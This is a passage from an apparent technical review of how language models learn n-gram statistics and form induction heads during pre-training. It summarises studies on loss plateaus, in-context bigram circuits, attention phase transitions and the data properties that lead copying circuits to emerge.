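The first part of this study extends Chang, Tu and Bergen's *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, saved 222 checkpoints from each, and recorded the loss on a million tokens. The models' predictions were most similar to unigrams at around step 1,000, after 33 million training tokens, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in that order.

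The early stages were also visible in the text the models generated. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models usually generated coherent sentences.

Unlike the average loss, the loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly. These changes were similar in all five runs, although the runs had different starting weights and read the texts in different orders. A typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The texts a model was reading at the time therefore can't explain the sudden changes. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after others. A circuit that needs several parts would fit this, but so would a model that replaces short n-grams with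 longer ones.

They then tested how well simple properties of the text predict each token's loss curve. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point, on a logarithmic scale of steps, at which its smoothed loss had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. Frequency alone explained 76% of the variance in this age. The properties were much worse at predicting forgetting, the total amount by which the smoothed loss rose during training. Frequency alone explained 8% of the variance in forgetting, and all the properties together explained 27%.

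Even the 76% should be read cautiously, because an early fall in loss doesn't always mean the model has learned the token well. Among 122 tokens that had very early ages of acquisition but were very improbable given the four preceding tokens, the model never improved on chance by more than 5% for 96% of them.

### Testing models on artificial n-gram text

Correlations on natural text don't show whether a model uses a statistic or only makes predictions that match it. To separate the two, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, generated random sequences of about 2,000 tokens from those counts, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on them. Sequences generated from bigrams contain pairs of adjacent tokens about as often as the Pile does, but have no grammar, topic or longer phrases.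 The best possible predictor of these sequences is the Pile's bigram table, which has a loss of 2.04 bits per byte of text. For sequences generated from unigrams, it is the unigram table, with a loss of 2.89.

On both kinds of text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It reached the low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The rise would be expected if the model was beginning to use longer contexts, because these give misleading clues in such sequences. Belrose and colleagues also retrained two small models with a slower initial increase in the learning rate, but this did not consistently change the shape of the curves.

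The second fall illustrates the difference between corpus bigrams and in-context bigrams. In a long sequence generated from corpus bigrams, the in-context bigram frequencies gradually approach those of the corpus, so a model could predict well using either. As with the in-context score, comparing the loss at different positions helps show which one the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found, in six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, that the loss was flat across positions early in training but declined along the sequence later in training.

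This supports their view that the first fall comes from corpus statistics and the second from in-context learning, though they call the evidence for the second correlational. The timing is also approximate. For bigram text, improvement along the sequence appeared only after step 8,000, well after the average loss had begun to fall again. The improvement might come from counting pairs, or from detecting that the text is meaningless and reverting to the corpus bigrams learned earlier.

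Belrose and colleagues see their results as evidence for a distributional simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. They prove that n-gram frequencies correspond to moments of the data, such as means and covariances, when each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This links the order in which language models learn to a similar order they found in image classifiers.

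*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, suggests another possible explanation. Networks might just learn the most common patterns, and those might happen to be simple. The importance of frequency in Chang and colleagues' results fits this suggestion, as does the theory of Im and colleagues, in which weights first grow in proportion to counts. To separate simplicity from frequency, researchers would need training data in which some complex patterns are more common than simple ones.

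### Rules chosen with the answer in view

Nguyen found that a model's top choice matches that of the best-fitting n-gram rule 68 to 79% of the time. This agreement also explains less than it seems to, but for a different reason than the 98% figure.

Each of Nguyen's rules keeps some of the last few tokens, drops others, and allows any token in place of the rest. After "the old grey cat", for example, one rule counts what followed that exact phrase in the corpus, another counts what followed "the cat", and another allows any word in place of "grey". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules. For every prediction, he selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's.

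His comparisons on the children's stories show how much this selection matters. A rule fixed in advance, which always used the longest match in the corpus up to seven tokens, agreed with the model's top choice 56.7% of the time. When he chose the match length separately for each prediction, agreement rose to 65.6%. Both methods use the same tables of counts, so the extra 8.9 points come entirely from choosing the length after seeing the model's answer. Using all 378 rules raised agreement to 78.0%, and a different measure of closeness gave the 79%.

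The larger set adds useful statistics, but it also makes a chance match more likely. If ten unrelated rules each had a 20% chance of agreeing with the model, at least one would agree 89% of the time. Nguyen's rules overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller, but his results don't show how much of the last 12 points comes from chance matches. Michaelov and colleagues' regression is much less flexible, because at each checkpoint the same three coefficients and a constant have to fit all 77,999 words.

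Nguyen found one way to predict in advance where his rules work. If five training runs that differ only in the order of the texts make similar predictions in some context, those predictions tend to be close to an n-gram rule. This is a step towards explanation, but it doesn't identify which rule will fit or the mechanism behind it.

His results during training agree with the later regression. The model's predictions at first became more similar to the rules in general, then moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer while continuing to approach rules that use six or seven.

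### A statistical phase before features form

These studies all compare outputs, so they don't show what happens inside a model while its predictions resemble those of an n-gram table. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a list of features. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to a particular kind of input, such as plural nouns. All checkpoints share the same list, so the researchers could track how strongly each feature was present over time.

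Most features began to form around step 1,000, after the loss had already fallen a great deal. To find out what the models had learned before then, the researchers compared the models' unigram and bigram distributions with those of the training text. Both came close to the text's distributions early in training, while the loss approached the lowest values possible using only unigram or bigram statistics. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a later feature-learning phase.

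The evidence that early checkpoints had learned little beyond bigram statistics comes from their loss, which would have been lower if they had made good use of longer contexts. The match between the distributions would not be enough to show this. A model's bigram distribution averages its predictions over all the contexts in which a token appears, and a model that uses the whole context perfectly has the same averages as the corpus. In the four-token language with fixed successors, for example, a model that copies each document's own successor of A still matches the corpus bigrams on average.

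The lack of features before step 1,000 also depends on the layer and the method. The main results concern one middle layer of each model, but in the first two layers of the smaller model, most features exist from the start of training. A crosscoder is designed to find features that respond to few inputs, so it may miss a bigram table spread across many directions.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two kinds of heads form in the same order, but the second range is surprisingly wide for a change that Olsson and colleagues found to be abrupt. Both findings can hold if a few heads learn to copy early and the model keeps developing features for particular kinds of repetition. Ge and colleagues found more generally that some features form abruptly and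 others gradually.

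## Simple statistics as the plateau before a jump

In natural text, a model can learn from both the corpus and the current context, so the two are hard to separate. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a task in which a stored table of corpus statistics is almost useless because every training sequence comes from its own random Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the current token alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

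For each sequence, the researchers randomly choose new successor probabilities for each token, with all possible sets of probabilities equally likely. They then generate 100 tokens from those probabilities. Most of their experiments use only two or three different tokens.

### Predicting from counts in the context

A model can use the sequence so far in two ways. An in-context unigram predictor counts how often each token has occurred in it. An in-context bigram predictor counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If the current token $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, $c_{ij}$ of them were $j$, and there are $k$ different tokens, the best estimate is

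$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

The added 1 and $k$ keep the estimate close to uniform until the sequence provides enough evidence. The researchers' post on *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives the example 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2, where the next token is 0. Nine of these 15 tokens are 1, so 1 has a unigram frequency of 60%. The current token, 2, has occurred twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the formula gives 0 and 1 a probability of 40% each and 2 a probability of 20%.

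For chains with two tokens, we can calculate the average loss of each predictor once the sequence is long enough for the counts to be accurate:

| Predictor | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.693 |
| Corpus bigrams | 0.677 |
| In-context unigrams | 0.564 |
| In-context bigrams | 0.481 |

Corpus bigrams help slightly because a chain that tends to repeat a token also contains more of that token, so across all sequences a token is followed by itself 59% of the time. But corpus bigrams achieve only 8% of the possible reduction in loss, and any larger gain has to come from the context. In-context unigrams achieve 61%.

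### Two drops in the loss

In transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, the loss fell quickly early in training, barely changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again until it was close to the lowest achievable. During the plateau, the loss matched that of the in-context unigram predictor.

Two models can have the same loss and make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the predictions directly. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical:

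$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q(j) \ln \frac{q(j)}{p(j)}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution from one of the simple predictors and $p$ is the model's. The model's predictions started out uniform. Its divergence from the in-context unigrams then fell almost to zero and stayed there throughout the plateau. At the second drop, this divergence rose and the divergence from the in-context bigrams fell. Ten runs with different random seeds followed the same course, although the second drop came at different times.

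In-context unigrams therefore explain the first drop by both standards, since they match the model's outputs and account for the change in loss, but they explain none of the second drop. In-context bigrams explain the second drop. Although they are a simple statistic, a transformer normally needs a circuit to compute them. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, as in an induction head. A one-layer transformer reached only the unigram loss, even with eight times as much training.

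The researchers found the same kind of progression when the next token depended on the previous two. Models with three heads per layer went from uniform predictions to in-context unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams. Models with a single head per layer got no further than bigrams.

### Whether the shortcut delays the circuit

The long plateau suggests that the unigram solution might be slowing learning. To test this, the researchers trained transformers only on chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run. Order still matters in these chains, but unigram statistics predict the next token no better than a uniform guess. The models learned much faster, with a single drop in loss and no unigram plateau. They also did well on the original mix of chains.

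This doesn't yet show that the shortcut causes the delay. Training might be faster simply because the circuit also lowers the loss more on the new data. With two equally common tokens, in-context bigrams lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.5 nats, and the whole gain depends on knowing which token followed which. In the original data, a model that has already learned the unigrams can lower its loss by only another 0.083 nats.

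*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* addresses this problem with a second experiment, which uses four tokens. The researchers kept the same equally balanced sequences but made a quarter of the training data sequences in which each token is independent of the one before, so that unigrams are the best predictor. On average over ten seeds, the induction head formed clearly later with the mixed data, even counting only the balanced sequences. For the same number of balanced sequences, the model trained on mixed data had seen a third more sequences in total. The mixed data did lead to a somewhat lower final loss.

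Induction earned the same reward on the balanced sequences in both cases, so that reward can't explain the delay. But the added sequences also penalize induction. In those sequences, the tokens that follow any given token are a sample of only about a quarter of the text, so in-context bigrams give a noisier estimate than in-context unigrams. In the original task, bigrams are the better choice in every long sequence. The experiment is good evidence that data which reward a shortcut can delay the formation of a circuit, but it doesn't show how much of the original plateau has this cause. The conference version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* says that the unigram solution "may delay" the final one, and notes that partial solutions speed up learning in other settings.

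The researchers also suggest a mechanism, based on a simplified model in which the first layer has one weight for each distance it can look back and the second layer has a table for matching tokens. From a uniform start, the first training step moves the second layer in the right direction, but it pushes the first layer most strongly towards the current token instead of the previous one. The weight for the previous token becomes the largest only after the second step, once the second layer has begun to match tokens. The first layer's progress thus depends on the second's, and this kind of mutual dependence can produce an S-shaped curve. If the two tokens are equally common, the strong initial push towards the current token disappears.

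The analysis also predicts that, as a side effect, the first layer should come to give extra weight to tokens three or five places back, which are of no use. This is because some chains tend to repeat tokens and others to alternate them, and averaged over chains, these tendencies cancel at even distances but not at odd ones. The same pattern appeared in ordinary two-layer transformers shortly before the second drop. But the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it doesn't fully reproduce the plateau it is meant to explain.

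A transformer may also learn a shortcut instead of a circuit. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarizes work by Kawata and colleagues in which transformers learned to rely on position when trained on data with little variety and formed induction heads when trained on more varied data, with a sharp transition between the two.

### Why the gradient almost vanishes

A model at the unigram plateau still makes large errors, so it isn't obvious why training makes so little progress. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, show that predictors which use too little context can sit at points where the loss is almost flat. For a weight $\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is

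$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \bigl(p_\theta(j) - p(j)\bigr)\, \frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(j)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $p_\theta(j)$ is the model's probability for token $j$ and $p(j)$ the true one. The gradient multiplies the model's error by the effect of the weight on its predictions, then averages over all contexts. It can be zero even if the error in every single context is large.

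In a chain of two tokens, 0 and 1, where each token repeats with probability 0.8, both tokens are equally common, so the in-context unigrams give 0 a probability of 0.5. This is 0.3 too low after a 0 and 0.3 too high after a 1. If changing a weight raises the probability of 0 by the same amount in both cases, it helps after a 0 and does equal harm after a 1, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Only a weight whose effect depends on the current token could reduce the error.

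Varre and colleagues built a two-layer transformer in which no weight has such an effect at the unigram solution. Each head in the first layer can copy the token from a fixed distance back. The second layer compares these copies with the end of the current text and attends to the positions that match. With one active head, the model computes in-context bigrams, and with two, it computes trigrams. When the model computes a shorter n-gram, some heads write nothing and the second layer doesn't read from them. Changing only what such a head writes, or only whether the second layer reads from it, leaves the output unchanged, so the weights that control each have no gradient.

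Attention to the wrong positions doesn't help the model leave the plateau either. When softmax gives a position almost no weight, small changes to the scores barely change that weight. The positions that do get weight all match the last few tokens of the text, so they carry no information about tokens further back. The model's errors therefore average out as in the two-token example.

The gradient vanishes completely only if the sequences are infinitely long and the attention is infinitely sharp, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. In their experiment with trigram chains, five different tokens and sequences of 32 tokens, the plateaus appeared in the attention as well as in the loss. At first, both first-layer heads attended equally to all earlier tokens. At the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token. Finally, one head shifted to the token before that, and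 the model began to predict from trigrams.

The result explains why a model that reaches one of these solutions would stay there for a while, but not why training reaches them, how long it stays or how it leaves. Under certain assumptions, a predictor that ignores the previous token and uses only the token before that is also near-stationary, so there are more near-stationary points than a single run visits.

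### What happens inside the model during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for signs of progress on several algorithmic tasks. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and must output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on new examples at every step, so it could not memorize the training set.

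During the plateau, the model could already copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong. Similar partial solutions appeared in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, a model learned whether the answer starts with a carried 1 before it learned the other digits. When rearranging a list, a model produced the right items in the wrong order.

The outputs also became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one. The model's hidden states (the vectors from which it computes its scores) became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 outside the first output position. Neither was true before training, so training caused both. The repetition did not depend on repetition in the data, since the model still used only a few different tokens in a task whose correct answers never contain the same token twice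 in a row.

Attention improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each answer. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. They then changed the attention directly:

- Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and reduced the peak similarity of the hidden states to about 0.6.
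- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau.
- Starting with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained model removed most of the plateau, while starting with its feed-forward layer did not.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation in time. They show that, in this task, learning where to attend is the main obstacle. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that the bump comes earlier in training when two-layer models have smeared keys.

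To check whether language models show the same symptoms, Gopalani and Hu had early checkpoints of four Pythia models generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity of the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers just repeated one token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another public language model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

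In language models, repetition and parallel hidden states can have a simpler cause. A model that predicts only from corpus unigrams makes the same prediction everywhere, so its hidden states need not differ between positions. If it always outputs its most probable token, it will repeat that token forever. Chang and colleagues' models came close to this after 100 steps. A language model's loss is also falling fast at this stage, so these checkpoints are not on a loss plateau. The check shows that both symptoms also occur in large models, but it doesn't show that they precede the formation of induction heads in those models.

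### A theory with a real discontinuity

Many of the jumps in this field could be smooth changes that happen quickly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) describe a case where theory predicts a true discontinuity. They studied a single attention layer that has to output the token before each position, the same job that a previous-token head does for an induction head. The tokens are independent and all equally common across the training data, so corpus statistics can't help. Counting the tokens in the current sequence helps somewhat, because the right answer is always one of them.

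Their theory is Bayesian and doesn't follow training step by step. It asks which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. By the symmetry of the task, they can write the attention matrix as a mixture of two patterns:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length. The matrix of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, attends to all positions equally, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The two coefficients therefore measure how much the layer averages over the whole text and how much it copies.

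With softmax, the attention weights at each position must sum to one, so more copying means less averaging, and a single number describes the pattern. For a range of data sizes, two patterns are each more probable than any similar pattern, one near uniform attention and one near copying. Copying becomes more probable relative to averaging as the number of training sequences increases, and at around 300 sequences the most probable pattern jumps from near uniform attention to near copying. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

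The softmax function helps explain why intermediate patterns do badly. In a sequence of 25 tokens, uniform attention gives the previous token 4% of the attention. Raising its score by one unit increases its share to only 10%, because the other 24 tokens still make up most of the softmax sum. Raising the score from three to four units increases the share from 46% to 69%. A weak preference for the previous token therefore requires larger weights but brings little benefit, while a strong preference can bring enough benefit to justify them.

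A linear attention layer, which leaves out the softmax, at first ignores the context. With more data, averaging grows continuously from zero, and copying then gradually takes over. This resembles the order in the Markov chain task, where models also learn in-context unigrams before in-context bigrams. With softmax, the layer averages by default, so the model doesn't have to learn to do it.

Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions on networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, and with a noisier method that samples from the Bayesian distribution. The attention patterns and losses closely matched the theory. For softmax attention, every run with Adam ended in the pattern the theory favours.

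Lavie and colleagues argue that copying with softmax attention appears without warning, which would make it impossible to predict from observable quantities. But the jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, and each point on the curve is a separate trained network, so a single training run could still show gradual progress. In Hoogland and colleagues' softmax language model, the connections between the previous-token heads and the future induction heads strengthened before the model showed any measurable induction. In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the network is also rewarded directly for copying at every position, whereas in a language model a previous-token head is useful mainly because other heads use its output. They leave open whether adding a second layer would change the type of transition.

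### From synthetic sequences to natural text

The clearest difference between these tasks and natural text is that loss plateaus on these tasks. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, loss fell in every stage, and the induction bump is a brief bend in a falling curve. Natural text contains many patterns of different strengths, so a model that has stopped improving on one is usually still improving on others.

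A model is also less likely to get stuck on corpus bigrams than on the in-context unigrams of the Markov chain task. Varre and colleagues derived their condition for a vanishing gradient for next-token prediction in general, but it holds only when no small change to the weights would let the model use more of the context. Im and colleagues' transformer doesn't meet this requirement. Even uniform attention gives it access to earlier tokens, so it can start to learn which words occur in the same texts while it is still learning corpus bigrams.

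The order of learning seems to carry over better from the Markov chain task to natural text. In the Markov chain task, a one-layer transformer can learn only in-context unigrams, and a two-layer transformer learns them before it learns induction. In natural text, one-layer models learn simple copying heads, which make a word more probable if it has already occurred. Wang and colleagues found that their two-layer language model behaved like a one-layer model until about the time its previous-token heads formed. Simple copying therefore probably comes before induction in language models too.

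Whether it also delays induction in natural language is unknown. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* leaves that extension as an open question, and the experiment with balanced chains would be hard to repeat on ordinary text. In a Markov chain, researchers can make every token equally common and still leave the order informative. But a passage of ordinary text that repeats "Mrs Dursley" also repeats "Dursley", so removing the repeated words would also remove the repeated pairs. The artificial language of Bietti and colleagues is closer to natural text in this respect and still lets researchers control its fixed and changing pairs separately.

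## Changing the training data to see whether a copying circuit forms

With Markov chains, removing the unigram signal from the data made induction heads form sooner. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, used data closer to natural language to study how much repetition a text needs before a transformer develops induction heads at all. A longer version of the study, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, adds more runs and revises some of the figures. Most of the models had two layers with eight heads each and were trained on a billion tokens. The researchers judged each model by the highest prefix-matching score among its heads.

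### Frequency and reliability

They describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens in a text that have already occurred in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that begin a pair the text has already contained:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)$$

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text, $c(w)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in it, and $c(b)$ is the same count for a pair $b$ of neighbouring tokens. In the text A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four begin a repeated pair (A B and E F), so the reliability is 0.5.

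In the four-token language, a 100-token document with a fixed successor, such as A B A B..., contains only two different tokens and two different pairs, so 98 of its 100 tokens and 97 of its 99 pairs are repeats. If each successor of A is drawn afresh, the document will almost certainly contain all four tokens and all six possible pairs, which leaves 96 repeated tokens and 93 repeated pairs.

| | Fresh successors | Fixed successors |
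|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reliability | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of repeating the latest successor | 69% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the corpus bigrams | 75% | 75% |

The two measures barely distinguish these documents, although copying outperforms the corpus table only when the successors are fixed. Reliability counts every repeated pair, including those that recur because they are common throughout the corpus. This matters less when the vocabulary has thousands of tokens and the texts are short, because few pairs repeat by chance, but phrases like "of the" still raise the reliability of ordinary English.

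### Which texts produce induction heads

The researchers first selected natural passages of 64 tokens from CC100, a corpus of web text, varying the share that contained a repeated pair from 30% to 100%. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and at 30% none formed. But passages with repeated pairs probably differ in other ways too, such as containing more lists and names.

They therefore generated text with chosen levels of repetition. They counted bigrams in CC100 with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and drew the first 32 tokens of each text from the resulting table without using any token twice. For each of the next 32 tokens, the procedure was as follows:

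1. If the current token has occurred before, draw one of its earlier successors, with a probability equal to the chosen reliability.
2. If that doesn't happen, draw some other token already in the text, with a probability equal to the chosen frequency.
3. If that doesn't happen either, draw a token that is new to the text.

They trained one model on each of 60 combinations, with frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed at any frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed if the reliability was 0.3 or higher. The researchers summarized the results with a formula for the best prefix-matching score, where $f$ is frequency, $r$ is reliability and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

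$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472 \ln f + 1.251 \ln r + 2.322)\bigr)$$

The boundary is set at a predicted score of one half, where $r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$. Reaching it requires a reliability $r$ of 0.89 at a frequency $f$ of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.019, so the formula is typically off by about 0.14 on the runs used to fit it.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Aoyama and colleagues support this by swapping the two values. They say the swap leaves the number of repeated pairs unchanged, but their published procedure doesn't quite achieve this. A successor copied from earlier in the text is itself a repeated token, so one copied pair often leads to another. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, nearly half the tokens in the second half of a text are repeats, instead of a tenth.

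Their conclusion still holds in a comparison that avoids this problem. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, about 9% of the tokens in the second half complete a repeated pair, and no induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only about 4% do, yet induction heads form. Whether they form seems to depend on how often copying would be right when the opportunity arises.

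### A cause of the circuit

All 60 data sets come from the same bigram table. The repetition rules distort its probabilities somewhat, but every run had corpus bigrams to learn. Induction heads formed only when pairs also recurred reliably within a text, so corpus bigrams alone were not enough to produce the circuit.

Whether the circuit formed depended on in-context bigrams. These statistics of the data explain why training favours the circuit, but we still need the circuit to explain how the model makes its predictions, because a model can benefit from in-context bigrams only if it can find the earlier pair in the text.

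Giving a model the corpus's n-gram counts could show which early gains remain when it doesn't have to learn those counts. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) adds n-gram counts to a transformer's input and finds that a standard model needs 46–89% more compute to reach the same loss. However, it reports results only from ten training tokens per parameter onwards.

The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 64-token passages from CC100 have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.30, and the formula predicts a score near zero. Yet induction heads did form in models trained on natural passages of this length.

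One likely reason is that the generated texts repeat all tokens at the same rate. In a natural passage, "Dursley" may follow "Mrs" nearly every time, while most other repeated words are followed by a different word each time. Copying then helps predict words like "Dursley" even though its average reliability is low. The researchers leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language.

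### Categories and common tokens

The CC100 table combines many properties of English, so the researchers also built nine artificial tables that varied three of them: whether the current token affects the next one, whether tokens belong to categories whose members tend to have the same successors, and how often each token occurs overall (the marginal distribution). The marginal distribution was uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian, as in natural language, where a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

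They generated text from each table at three levels of repetition:

| Frequency and reliability | Tables that produced induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the Zipfian table with categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six in which the current token affects the next |

Categories and the marginal distribution therefore seem to matter only near the boundary. Heads form regardless of them when repetition is strong, and they aren't enough to make heads form when it is weak. The evidence for their role is thin because it comes from one table that succeeded where five others failed.

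In three of the tables, each token is independent of the last. Models trained on data from these tables formed no induction heads, as judged by prefix-matching score, even at the highest level of repetition. But they often completed repeated pairs correctly, and some of their heads raised the score of the right token. The researchers can't explain the discrepancy and suggest there may be another mechanism for copying. The current token doesn't help predict the next in the original tables, so whatever the models use probably depends on pairs in the text.

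The results also don't show that induction generally requires stable corpus bigrams, since heads formed without them in the Markov chain task.

### Predicting when the heads appear

The researchers also varied the number of texts in each training step, $B$, and the number of tokens in each text, $C$. To date the emergence of induction heads, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend. Using 35 models, they estimated the number of steps before this point as

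$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each step contains $BC$ tokens, so the heads form after about $e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$ training tokens. Doubling the number of texts per step therefore makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. The rule omits model size because it made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

For six settings, the researchers trained models with three different random seeds. The rule's predictions compare with the average results as follows:

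| Texts per step | Tokens per text | Predicted steps | Observed steps | Observed tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 |

The largest errors are between 30% and 40%, which is small given that the observed steps vary by a factor of 25. The researchers report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates the rule's accuracy. Both counts contain the factor $BC$, so they would rise together even if the predicted number of steps were poor. A better test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit, and in that test the rule explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

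The first version of the study had a simpler rule, in which the number of steps is inversely proportional to the square root of $BC$. (Its main text multiplies by the square root, but the derivation divides by it.) The models in that version made ten passes over 100 million tokens instead of one pass over a billion, so the exponents may depend on the training set-up.

The rule's constant seems to depend on the model and training setup. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer model on about 100,000 tokens per step, in texts of at least 1,000 tokens. The rule predicts that induction would start at about step 1,500, but the model's induction heads began to form around step 8,500. The model had no feed-forward layers, a much smaller vocabulary and a constant learning rate, and the rule accounts for none of these differences.

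### Earlier heads and the final loss

Models that formed induction heads earlier did not always have a lower final loss. With 1,024-token texts, increasing the number of texts per step from 4 to 64 made the heads appear in fewer steps and lowered the final loss. Increasing it from 64 to 512 made them appear in slightly fewer steps still, but the final loss rose. Varying the length of the texts also gave a V-shaped relationship between emergence time and final loss. To make the comparison fair, the researchers evaluated every model on 64-token passages.

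A simple explanation is that the budget is fixed at a billion tokens, so using more texts per step leaves fewer steps. With 512 texts per step, training lasts only about 1,900 steps, and induction heads appear after more than 40% of them. With 16 texts per step, there are about 61,000 steps, and the heads appear after 5% of them. Using more texts per step makes the gradient more accurate, but eventually the improvement no longer makes up for having fewer steps. The result is therefore no evidence that early induction heads harm a model, because the number of texts per step affects both when the heads appear and the loss.

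### Adding text to copy

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) changed the data without changing the number of training steps. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile and added snippets made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Snippets preceded half of the natural texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds.

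In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers, by about three layers and two layers respectively. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had strong induction heads in earlier layers. All these measurements come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the snippets made induction heads form sooner.

Adding snippets didn't consistently improve the models. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were about the same with and without them. On 19 simple tasks that models had to infer from examples, such as capitalizing a word, the results were similar at the smaller sizes, but the largest model did best with natural text alone. Loss on natural text was higher with snippets at every size.

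To see how much the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. The models trained only on natural text lost more of their accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Parameters | Extra loss with forward copies (nats) | Accuracy lost, natural text only | Accuracy lost, with forward copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 0.17 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
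| 0.5 billion | 0.11 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

They conclude that the snippets produced more redundant copying heads instead of a circuit that the model depends on. The measurements are noisy, though. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

The snippets also replaced natural text. If each one had its own training sequence, as the paper's description suggests, about a fifth of all sequences contained no natural language. That alone could explain some of the extra loss.

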